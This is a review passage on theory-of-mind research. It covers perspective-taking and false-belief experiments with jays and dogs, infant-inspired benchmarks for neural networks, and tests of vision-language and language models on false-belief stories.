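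Most of these analyses included only seven birds, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. But the original studies were small too. The new experiments used the same laboratory and many of the same jays, so differences in method are less likely to explain the different results. Amodio and colleagues suggest that the jays, which were about five years older, may have lost interest in protecting their food. They also suggest that the original studies overestimated the effects.

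These failures involved Eurasian jays choosing where or what to cache, so they don't directly contradict the work on re-caching in scrub-jays. Brecht and colleagues found that scrub-jays didn't hide food from an onlooker on a video screen or re-cache it afterwards, but this may only mean that a bird on a screen doesn't look like a threat.

### Stealing in the dark

Experiments with dogs usually test when a dog will steal food. A person puts down some food, forbids the dog to take it, and then changes whether she can see the dog. *Canine perspective-taking* (Huber and Lonardo, 2023) reports that dogs take forbidden food more often when the person turns her back, closes her eyes or is busy with something else than when she watches them. Povinelli's chimpanzees, by contrast, seemed to ignore people's eyes when begging.

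A dog might do this because it has learned that open eyes mean trouble. So in a 2013 study, Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues varied the lighting. An experimenter forbade 28 dogs to take food in a dark room. One lamp could light up the experimenter, and another could light up the food.

| What was lit | Trials in which the dogs stole the food |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| Only the experimenter | 66% |
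| Only the food | 60% |
| Both | 41% |

With the experimenter in the room, the dogs stole less when a light was on the food, and they waited longer before taking lit food than food in the dark. The light should have made no difference if they had cared only about whether they could see the experimenter. When she left the room, they took lit food sooner than food in the dark, so they don't simply dislike lit food. They may have understood that she could see them at the lit food, or they may have learned at home that people step in when a dog goes for food in a bright place.

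Dogs can also take account of what a person might hear. In a 2010 study of twenty dogs, all those tested while the person was looking away took food from a silent container rather than a noisy one. Only 40% of those tested while she was watching did so, when keeping quiet would not have helped. Some of the dogs came from a shelter, so this ability doesn't seem to require living in a family home.

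### Can she see me, or can I see her?

A dog that avoids every spot from which it can see a person will usually also avoid the spots where she can see it, so it can often stay out of sight by attending only to what it can see itself. *Domestic dogs are sensitive to a human's perspective* (2009) tried to find out whether dogs also respond to what the person can see. A dog could see two toys, one behind a transparent barrier and one behind an opaque one, while the person asking it to fetch could see only the one behind the transparent barrier. The dogs brought that toy more often than they did when she could see both toys or neither. In a second experiment, they did not take into account what she had seen earlier.

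*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the goggles test for dogs. The dogs explored two tunnels of different colours, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque one. They couldn't see the screens from where they later stood, but they remembered which tunnel had which, since 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen when an experimenter made interesting noises on the other side.

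The experimenter then looked through one of the tunnels at a bucket. The dogs tended to look where she had turned her head, regardless of whether the screen in her tunnel was transparent or opaque. In another experiment, sixty dogs could steal a treat from in front of either tunnel while she hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. They showed no preference for the treat she couldn't see, though they hesitated longer if she was in the room than if she had left. They may not have tried very hard, because choosing wrongly had no consequences and they could usually eat both treats.

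Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Canine perspective taking*, had more success with a test based on the one with the ravens. A dog explored a room with a plate of food on each side. A gap in a curtain let it see a woman chopping carrots when it was at one plate, but not when it was at the other. She later forbade it to take some sausage from the plates, then left. When a loudspeaker played the sound of chopping, 28 of 36 dogs went first to the plate from which they hadn't been able to see her. When it played street noise instead, 20 of 37 did so, about the number expected by chance.

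The dogs preferred the plate nearer the sound, so they weren't running away from it. They seem to have combined the sound with a memory from a single visit, with no one in the room whose behaviour they could have read. But Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a dog could succeed by avoiding the place where it had seen the woman, without considering what she could see. The dogs failed when the tunnels removed that option.

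### Which person should a dog trust?

In the knower-guesser test, a dog can tell that someone is hiding food but not which container it goes into. One person, the knower, watches the food being hidden, while another, the guesser, doesn't. Each then points to a different container. A dog that understands how people come to know things should follow the knower, who saw where the food went.

In 2014, Maginnity and Grace tested up to sixteen dogs in each of several versions of their experiment. In *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following* (2017), Catala, Mang and colleagues tested another sixteen and added a condition in which both people looked in the same direction. The hider knelt between them, so one faced the food and the other faced away.

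| How the two people differed | Dogs followed the knower |
|---|---|
| The guesser was out of the room | 73% in 2014, 72% in 2017 |
| The guesser covered her eyes and the knower her cheeks | 64% |
| The guesser looked at the ceiling | 62% |
| They looked the same way from different sides of the hider | 62% |
| Both had seen the hiding | 53%, close to chance |

In the condition that Catala and colleagues added, 13 of the 16 dogs followed the knower on their first trial, so they can't have learned to do so during the test. They also had to consider where each person was, because noticing which way each head was turned wouldn't have helped on its own.

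Abdai and Miklósi think that skill at following lines of gaze is enough to explain this. A dog may prefer to follow someone who was facing the action over someone who was facing empty space. They add that when researchers gave people a similar test, some explained their choices by what the other people in the test had seen or knew, while some cited visible cues such as a turned head. If people can pass in either way, we can't tell from a dog's success which way it used.

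### Advice from a mistaken person

Lonardo, Volter and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with 260 dogs to test whether dogs respond to false beliefs (*Dogs follow human misleading suggestions more often when the informant has a false belief*). Each dog first learned that a woman, the communicator, gave good advice about which of two buckets held food. In the single test trial, the dog and the communicator both saw someone put sausage in bucket A. The same person then moved it to bucket B while the dog watched. The communicator either watched too or was out of the room. In both cases, she then recommended bucket A, which was now empty.

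Most dogs ignored her advice and went to bucket B. But in the first experiment, 48% followed it if she had missed the move, compared with 29% if she had seen it. Distraction doesn't explain this difference. Heyes's submentalising account would suggest that the dogs forgot the move because her return afterwards distracted them, but when the researchers had her watch the move, leave and come back, only 28% followed her advice.

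The result is still odd, because one might expect a dog to trust a mistaken person less. Children who took a version of the test behaved more as expected. *Investigating belief understanding in children in a nonverbal ambiguous displacement and communication setting* (Guran, Lonardo and Tünte, 2023) reports that the children mostly chose the full container if the adult was mistaken, and chose at random if she knew better. Huber and Lonardo speculate that dogs may forgive an honest mistake but suspect a person who knowingly gives bad advice. If so, the dogs were thinking about the person's intentions as well as her beliefs.

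The results also differed by breed. In the third experiment, 55% of Border collies followed the mistaken communicator and 30% followed the knowing one. Terriers showed the opposite pattern, with 20% following the mistaken communicator and 50% the knowing one. There were forty dogs of each type, so only about twenty in each condition. Breeders selected collies to work closely with people and terriers to work more independently, which might explain why collies follow advice more readily, but not why terriers would follow advice more often when it comes from someone who knows it is wrong. As with the macaques and the raisin, the test is easier to pass if a difference in either direction counts.

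Even a consistent difference wouldn't show that dogs attribute false beliefs. A dog can observe the communicator's absence, and Huber and Lonardo grant that the dog could use the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The dog might also have treated her as ignorant rather than mistaken.

### Bells behind her back

Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in the communicator's behaviour. In *Is dogs' tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans' auditory perspective?*, the communicator faced the wall throughout the hiding and could follow it only by sound, because the bucket lids had bells on them. For some dogs, she could hear the hider move the food from A to B. For others, the hider moved it silently, so she should have thought it was still in A. In a control condition, the hider was also silent, but the communicator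 turned round and watched.

The table shows how many dogs followed her advice to choose the empty bucket, with eighty dogs in each group.

| What the communicator could tell | Dogs that chose the empty bucket |
|---|---|
| She missed the silent move | 50% |
| She heard the move | 39% |
| She saw the silent move | 38% |

The differences were in the same direction as in 2021 but were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). The researchers had planned to test enough dogs to give the study about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one. When they combined the new data with the 2021 data, the dogs did follow the mistaken communicator significantly more often. But the combined analysis includes the result they were trying to extend, so it supports that result only weakly.

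This time Lonardo and colleagues had predicted the direction of the result. They proposed that another individual's belief can automatically bias a subject's own choice, even if the belief is irrelevant to the task. Unlike the explanation about honest mistakes, this one does not require the dog to judge whether the communicator is honest. The dogs may also have failed to realise that a person standing still and facing a wall was listening. *Popperian Dogs*, a review from March 2026, says only that dogs "might distinguish what they and others can see at the same time", which is a simpler ability.

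### What thieves and pets have learned

Jays and dogs both learn from experience, but they learn different things. A jay that steals learns that a bird can take food hidden by another. It doesn't learn what happens to its own food after another bird has watched it hide that food, because only a victim of theft would learn that. If stealing alone makes a jay protect its caches, the jay has somehow applied what it learned as a thief to situations where it could be the victim. This is harder to explain with a behaviour rule than robbed jays becoming more careful would be.

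A dog that lives with people sees every day what they do when they are facing it, when the lights are on and when they have left the room, so it can learn these patterns directly. Older dogs in the 2021 experiments were less likely to follow the communicator's bad advice, whatever she had seen. Dogs succeed most clearly in tests with cues they know from home, and they did worse with tunnels and muffled bells. We would expect this if dogs mostly rely on what they have learned about people's behaviour.

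Wolves also respond to human attention in some conditions, so living with people doesn't fully explain why dogs do. Breed may matter too. In a 2017 study of 171 dogs, 64% first stole the treat that their owner couldn't see. This preference appeared in independent breeds such as hounds but not in cooperative breeds such as shepherds and retrievers. The cooperative dogs may understand just as much about what their owners see but be less inclined to use that knowledge to steal.

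People had also raised the ravens by hand. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that children also depend on adults and learn from them, yet nobody concludes that children's mindreading is not real. This is fair, because a long education can produce either an understanding of minds or a set of rules. Abdai and Miklósi make a related complaint about the jays. Both sides agree that the birds learned from experience, but neither has shown what kind of experience is enough for an animal to take another's perspective.

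Researchers could test this more easily with jays than with dogs, because they can control whether a jay has ever stolen. They could let some jays steal from trays and let others only watch trays move from one cage to the next. If van der Vaart and colleagues are right about why thieves re-cache, both groups should start moving food that another bird has watched them hide. If the jays are instead projecting their own experience of stealing, only the thieves should start moving their food.

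## Can machine learning systems pass tests designed for infants?

Researchers have used artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting their internal settings to fit examples, to find out how much a system can learn about agents just by watching them. The researchers choose the examples, so they can know everything a network has watched agents do, whereas nobody knows this about a jay or a pet dog.

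### A false-belief test in a maze

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to watch agents move around mazes of 11 by 11 squares and predict what they would do next. One part of ToMnet summarises how an agent behaved in earlier mazes, another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. The researchers didn't build in any assumption that agents have goals or make plans.

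ToMnet still learned to predict which objects agents would go for. If an agent had taken a long path to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for the orange object again from anywhere in a new maze. If an agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would usually take whatever was nearby. Ten-month-olds in the 2017 study with the blue and yellow targets similarly seemed to infer how much an agent valued a target from the effort it made to reach it.

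For the false-belief test, the agents were neural networks too. Each could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it, while ToMnet could see the whole maze. An agent had to step on a star before collecting its favourite of four objects. One time in ten, the objects swapped places as the agent reached the star. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent's next move was the same as if nothing had changed.

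The researchers then set up mazes in which an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star. When the star was close enough for the agent to see the swap, the agent became much less likely to turn back. When the star was farther away, the swap did not affect its next move. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern, but less sharply, because they overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

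ToMnet could have learned this from examples of mistaken agents. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) raises this objection to a similar network and says that about 10% of the scenarios in the training data involved false beliefs. But Rabinowitz and colleagues had also trained a ToMnet on mazes without swaps, and its predictions showed the same pattern.

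That control rules out learning from other agents' mistakes, but ToMnet might still have learned a rule about behaviour, such as that agents head back to where they passed their favourite object, or that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move. With either rule, ToMnet would make roughly the right predictions without representing beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues themselves warn against crediting the result to anything special about ToMnet's design.

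### From looking times to prediction errors

Researchers ran most of ToMnet's tests in the same kind of maze they had trained it in. Two groups then adapted infant experiments into benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems, to check whether a network can handle unfamiliar situations. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) introduced the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), and Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) introduced *AGENT*.

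In both, the network first watches one or more familiarisation videos of an agent, then two test videos, one that fits the agent's earlier behaviour and one that doesn't. In BIB, the unexpected video usually looks more like the familiarisation videos, so a network that responds only to visual novelty should get the answer wrong.

The researchers measure how wrong a network's predictions are, because they can't measure how long it looks at something. Suppose an agent can step left, coded as −1, or right, coded as +1. A network that has learned to minimise its average squared error, and that gives a step to the right a 90% chance, will predict 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the agent steps right, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If it steps left, the squared error is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24. A network that gives each direction a 50% chance predicts 0 and has a squared error of 1 either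 way.

BIB's networks predict either the agent's next movement or the whole next frame of the video. A network's largest error at any step is its surprise score for that video. The network gets a pair of videos right if the unexpected one has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because alternatives such as the average gave lower scores. This is sensible if an agent reveals its goal in a single turn, but they also chose the measure that made the networks look best.

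### Shapes in a maze

BIB's videos show simple shapes moving around a maze, seen from above. The table lists BIB's tasks and the range of scores for three networks based on ToMnet's design.

| Task | What the agent does first | What should be more surprising | Networks' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | After the objects swap places, it goes to the other object | 26–48% |
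| Different agents | Keeps choosing one object | It goes to the other object (less surprising if a new agent does this) | 48–50% |
| Blocked goal | Keeps choosing one object | It goes to the other object (less surprising if walls surround its usual one) | 74–82% |
| Efficiency | Goes around a barrier to an object | It takes the same detour after the barrier has gone or moved | 93–99% |
| Inefficient agent | Takes detours, either around a barrier or for no reason | It takes a needless detour (less surprising if it always did) | 50–74% |
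| Key | Fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | It fetches the key when no barrier is in its way | 67–80% |

The networks had trained on most of a set of 28,000 episodes, none of which had an unexpected ending. In some, an agent travelled across the maze to the only object. In others, it consistently chose the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the preference task, a network had to combine what it had learned about travelling with what it had learned about choosing.

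None of the three networks managed this. Two mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object it had chosen before. The third scored only 26% because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. Infants seem to expect the opposite in Woodward's test with the bear and the ball.

Some of the higher scores are also misleading. Two of the networks predicted efficient movement about equally for agents that had always taken pointless detours and for agents that had not. In the key task, all three did well when there was no barrier, but scored only 47% to 63% when they had to distinguish a barrier that blocked the object from one that didn't. They seem to have learned that agents go straight to objects, without learning what the key was for.

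### Walking through walls

AGENT uses three-dimensional animations in which a cone, cube or sphere jumps over walls, climbs ramps and crosses gaps. It has four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences.** The agent chooses one of two objects, and should choose it again when the objects move or the obstacles change.
- **Action efficiency.** An obstacle disappears, shrinks or gains a door, and the agent should change its route to suit.
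- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent takes a detour behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle that explains the detour.
- **Costs and rewards.** The agent overcomes a harder obstacle for one object than for another, and should later choose the first.

Shu and colleagues asked 300 adults to rate how surprising a sample of the videos were. The average rating was higher for every unexpected video than for its expected counterpart, and a typical individual rated the unexpected video as more surprising in 91% of pairs.

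The researchers then compared an extended version of ToMnet with a model that had a built-in planner and physics simulator. They gave both models the objects' positions, so neither had to work them out from the picture.

| What the training left out | ToMnet version | Model with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial from each scenario | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario | 71% | 94% |

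With full training, the network did about as well as a person, but partly by using shortcuts. In some preference trials, for example, the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the agent's choice without using its earlier ones.

The most striking failure was on trials where the unexpected video showed the agent passing through a wall. When Shu and colleagues left these trials out of the training, the network got only 5% of them right. In nearly every pair, it rated the video of the agent passing through the wall as less surprising than the other video. It had apparently learned that agents prefer direct routes but not that walls are solid.

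### Infants take the same test

Gandhi and colleagues based BIB on how infants had behaved in earlier experiments, but no infant had yet taken it. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the videos to eleven-month-olds over Zoom. In the main experiment, 47 to 49 infants completed each of the six tasks. They looked reliably longer at the unexpected video in only two, the preference task (*p* = 0.049) and the efficiency task (*p* = 0.008). A smaller experiment had given the same result for both.

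In the task with different agents, the infants tended to look longer when the new agent appeared, perhaps simply because it was new. They may have failed the key task because they had never used such a key. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest that infants may have treated a rearranged maze as a different place, where the agent might want something else. Whatever the reasons for these failures, a system that passes all of BIB isn't behaving like these infants.

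The researchers tested BIB's three networks on the same videos. The clearest difference was in the preference task, where infants expected the agent to go for the same object and the networks didn't. Stojnić and colleagues also report that infants, unlike the networks, expect agents that have been inefficient to become efficient in a new maze, but this is less convincing. The infants didn't look reliably longer when such an agent took another needless detour (*p* = 0.119). The claim depends on this result not differing significantly from the one for efficient agents, which isn't good evidence that the two are the same.

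Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how far each network's scores were from the infants' across all six tasks, and the distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. An imaginary observer that was always equally surprised by both videos came closer, at 0.14. However, this measure favours an observer with no expectations, because infants vary so much in how long they look that their average scores are close to zero. A network with perfect scores could also have ended up far from the infants.

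### Is a large error like a long look?

In the experiment with infants, each video froze once the agent reached an object, and researchers timed how long the infant looked, stopping when the infant looked away for two seconds or a minute had passed. Being bored or liking the shape can affect how long an infant looks, but not the network's score, which comes from one moment in the video.

Prediction error is therefore a more direct measure of what a system predicted, but it covers everything the system predicts, including things unrelated to agents. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) shows how much this can matter in tests of two world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. In some videos, an object jumped to a new place, which no action could have caused, and in others, something only changed colour. In one environment, one model's peak error was only 1.3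 times as high for the jump as for the colour change, while the other model's was 7.5 times as high.

Infants present a similar difficulty, since they may also look longer at something simply because it is new. In both cases, researchers need controls to establish what caused the reaction, though with a network they can run thousands of controls. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes locating the surprise within a video, which could help separate errors about an agent from errors about the background.

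Differences in training make the comparison harder to interpret. The infants saw eight short videos before the test, while the networks trained on thousands of episodes in similar mazes. But the infants had also spent eleven months watching people fetch things, and the networks had never seen a person. Gandhi and colleagues meant the extra episodes to be a generous substitute for the infants' few minutes of familiarisation. They also allow systems to train on other material first.

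So the networks' failures show that these videos weren't enough for these networks, not that a system can't learn from experience what infants know. Success after training on videos very similar to the test wouldn't show much either, as AGENT's shortcuts illustrate. A better comparison would use a system that had learned from ordinary video and had seen few or no animated mazes. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports on this kind of training, but for the behaviour of objects rather than agents.

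### What a built-in planner assumes

Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, took the opposite approach and built the relevant knowledge into their model. It uses inverse planning to work out each agent's goal from its movements. It also estimates which object the agent prefers and how efficient the agent usually is, based on the eight familiarisation videos. The model counts a test video as surprising if it has to revise these estimates sharply, or if the agent's movements are improbable whatever its goal.

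The model scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every part of BIB, including the tasks the infants later failed. It needed almost no training, although Tan and colleagues used artificial examples to set the weight of each kind of surprise.

But the model was given a great deal of information in advance, including that a straight step takes one unit of effort and a diagonal step takes √2, that agents can't walk through barriers, and that keys work on locks. It also received the positions of everything in the maze directly, though a version that extracted them from three-dimensional scenes did about as well.

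Most importantly, the model assumes that an agent's goal is always an object, never a place, although the preference task tests which of the two an observer expects the agent to pursue. The planning model for AGENT makes the same assumption. By contrast, the three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' experiments seemed to use what they had seen to decide between an object and a place.

The high scores therefore show that knowledge of goals, costs and obstacles is enough to pass, but not that infants have this knowledge in the same form or were born with it. The scores also provide no evidence about understanding beliefs because this model, like Baker and colleagues' model, assumes that the agent knows the maze.

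Models like this also take a lot of work to build. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) notes that programs combining physics with reasoning about agents typically take thousands of lines of code. It presents another way to write them, and the resulting model makes the same prediction as the infants in the 2017 study about effort. Someone still has to decide in advance which goals the agents can have and how much effort their actions take.

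### Models that can describe what they see

The networks in BIB and AGENT were small by today's standards, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) mentions later attempts at these tasks with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It also mentions a 2024 study that still found limitations in how neural networks attribute goals. Li, Yasuda, Dillon and colleagues (2024) introduced a successor benchmark that also covers beliefs and social ties.

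Many leading systems are now vision-language models, which take in pictures and reply in words. Researchers usually test them by asking questions, which is more like asking a four-year-old about Maxi than timing how long an infant looks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two tests that psychologists have used with adults. Newer models have since come out.

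In one test, the model sees some blocks on a table and a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides one block, such as the largest, from the director. If the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the model should choose the largest one that the director can see.

| What Zhang and colleagues asked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which blocks can the director see? | 71% |
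| Which block should you move? | 12% |
| Which block should you move? (asked after the model had first said what the director can see) | 59% |

When the models only had to choose a block, they picked the hidden one 78% of the time. Seven of the nine never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all twelve scenes. The failures don't seem to come from poor vision or a misunderstanding of the instructions, because models were nearly always correct on an easier version, given to seven of them, in which the hidden block didn't compete with the right answer.

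Three of the models went from no correct choices to at least ten out of twelve when they had to say what the director could see before choosing, but GPT-5.4 still got none right. The three that improved could evidently work out the director's view but didn't use it unprompted, which resembles the distinction between competence and performance in three-year-olds.

The other test is closer to the infant experiments. It uses short silent films of two triangles, in which one might chase, coax or trick the other. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to describe each film, and other language models rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. For the films about coaxing and trickery, the nine models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. For simple chases, their scores were much closer to the adults'.

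However, the models received each film, which lasted about twenty seconds, as a single picture made up of sixteen numbered stills. Chasing is fairly easy to recognise from a few positions, but coaxing may depend on small hesitations that fall between the frames. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check how well the language models' ratings of the adults' descriptions would match the ratings people had given them. The low scores could reflect trouble with intentions, with reconstructing movement, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving adults the same stills.

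## What do false-belief stories show about language models?

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. They can read a story and answer questions about it, so researchers can give them almost the same false-belief tests they give four-year-olds. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that some models pass.

In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the start of a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and measured the probability of each word it might add next. "Chocolate" got 99%. When the sentence was about what Sam sees after opening the bag, "popcorn" got 100%, so the model was still tracking what was really inside. Kosinski argued that we should either accept that such models have a theory of mind or doubt the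 tests we use on children.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rewrote the stories so that Sam should no longer think the bag holds chocolate. He made the bag see-through, made Sam unable to read, or had a trusted friend tell her about the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still assigned "chocolate" a probability of at least 95% in each case, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Adding an irrelevant space to one prompt also changed which snack GPT-3.5 predicted Sam would be delighted about.

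Kosinski published a larger study in 2024, using forty tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant wrote them from scratch without knowing the hypothesis. Hu, Sosa and Ullman report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. They also describe a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 did at least as well as humans on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

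### One cat and four versions

In another of Kosinski's stories, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home, and the model has to predict where he will look for the cat. The table shows how changes to the story can rule out shortcuts.

| Version | Where John should look | Shortcut that gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
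| Original | Basket | Name the place where the cat is |
| John watches Mark move the cat | Box | Name the place where the cat started |
| John was away, but both containers are see-through | Box | Expect anyone who missed the move to be wrong |
| John was away, but Mark phoned to tell him about the move | Box | Expect people to look where they last saw something |

Each shortcut gives the right answer in every version above its own, so a model has to pass all four versions before we can exclude every shortcut. A model that passes them all could still be using the rule that people look for something where they last saw it or heard it was. But a rule that covers both seeing and hearing is already close to keeping track of what John believes.

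GPT-3.5 passed the original version, giving the basket a probability of 98%. It failed Ullman's see-through and phone-call versions, still choosing the old place with a probability of at least 90%. Ullman also asked where Mark would think the cat was after Mark and John came home together. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

### Which changes still cause errors?

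de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. They gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which are reasoning models, meaning that their developers trained them to work through a problem in writing before answering. All four got full marks when someone told the character about the move. They also got full or half marks on nearly all the stories about misleading labels, including full marks on almost every one with a see-through container.

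However, they did badly when a story about a moved object included a see-through container. Three of the models scored zero and GPT-5 got half marks. All four scored zero when the object was on top of the containers, where anyone could see it. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's reasoning contained the phrase "classic false belief task", and its conclusion was that Adu would look on the chest.

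de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. If so, the mistake is about what is visible in a room, and a model could make it while keeping track of beliefs quite well. The right answer is also less obvious than it looks, because Adu might walk towards the chest before he notices the suitcase. de Haan and colleagues didn't give these stories to people, so we don't know how many would make the same "mistake".

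The version in which John watches the move causes a different problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 for reworded stories about moved objects.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
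| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |

GPT-4o's pattern of answers resembles that of three-year-olds, and o1-preview's resembles that of many four- to six-year-olds. Perhaps o1-preview responded as if the questions were a trick, as the older children did. Its perfect score on false beliefs is much less impressive given that it usually gave the wrong answer when nobody in the story was mistaken.

GPT-5 did better on a test that psychologists had given to adults in 2007. In the test, a character has reason to think that an object is in a blue container, but it is really in a red one. Adults who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look in the red container. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look in the blue container at about 100%, and in the red one at 0%,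 so information about the object's real location didn't affect its answer. GPT-4o made many errors.

Models still got other questions wrong in 2026. *CoMMET* (2026) found that even Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes when explaining why a character was surprised. In another task, a child looks for something in one of two possible places and doesn't find it. Models sometimes failed to conclude that it must be in the other place, although this seems to test elimination more than mindreading. Newer models released since then may not make the same errors.

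### How much should a few failures count?

Ullman thinks a model's failures on altered stories should count for a lot. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but can't do 213 × 261. We would conclude that it had memorised small products, and wouldn't credit it with 99% of the ability to multiply. Similarly, a model that understands beliefs should give a different answer about what Sam thinks is in the bag when the bag is see-through.

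But five-year-olds and adults also make odd mistakes about beliefs. If we don't conclude that they lack the concept of belief, we need a reason to conclude it about a model with a similar record. Ullman's reason is that we can consider how an answer was produced. Children hear far less language than a model reads, and we have other grounds for thinking that their minds work like ours.

The kind of error seems more informative than the number of errors. GPT-3.5 gave the usual answer whatever Ullman changed, which suggests it was following a familiar plot. The reasoning models adjusted their answers when a friend gave the character information or when the character couldn't read the label, but mostly failed when they had to work out for themselves what was in view. We would expect this pattern from a system that tracks beliefs but has trouble understanding scenes. The true-belief scores are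 evidence against this explanation, because a story in which John watches the move requires hardly any understanding of scenes.

Models could also track beliefs without a special ability for it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found signs that models handle these stories partly with general mechanisms they also use for false photographs, which show a scene that has since changed.

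### Has the model already read the test?

An ape may have learned from experience how people behave, which is why Dennett wanted the test to be new to it. Unlike an ape, a language model may have been trained on Wimmer and Perner's paper, the story about Sally and Anne, the correct answers and many articles explaining them.

Memorising a test story is a different problem from an animal's learning history. A dog that has learned that people look for things where they last saw them knows something true about people and can use it in new situations. A model that has memorised that Sally looks in the basket may have learned nothing about people. Models also have the dog's problem, because they can learn the same rule from ordinary text, which often describes people looking for their keys where they left them.

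New stories rule out memorised answers. Researchers can write them by hand, as Kosinski's assistant did, or generate them with a program. The program ExploreToM strings together random actions, such as entering a room or moving an apple, and tracks what each character believes. It can also search for especially difficult stories, and GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some types of story.

But a model can still recognise a false-belief test and give the usual answer if a new story keeps the old plot and only changes details, such as John's cat to Adu's flower. Ullman's changes do more to prevent this, because they make the usual answer wrong. They work less well once they are public, though, and Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably making things harder for future researchers. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason, but the kinds of change they used had been public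 for more than two years. So similar cases in the reasoning models' training data may partly explain why they passed the version in which someone tells the character about the move.

### Mouldy crisps

A model that has only learned to answer questions about beliefs may not use those answers for anything else. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested this in *SimpleToM* (2024) with 1,147 two-sentence stories. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers approved in every respect. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Guessing would give a score of 50% on each question.

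| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

People who answered the questions for fifty of the stories were much more consistent across the three types. A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so the models that scored below 50% seem to have judged Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when prompted to think step by step.

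The models did better when Gu and colleagues gave them, in the next prompt, their own answer about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what the character would do and from 25% to 84% on judging whether that action was reasonable. So, like some of the vision-language models in the test with the director, it could use the information but often didn't without this reminder. GPT-4o still scored only 42% on judging whether the action was reasonable.

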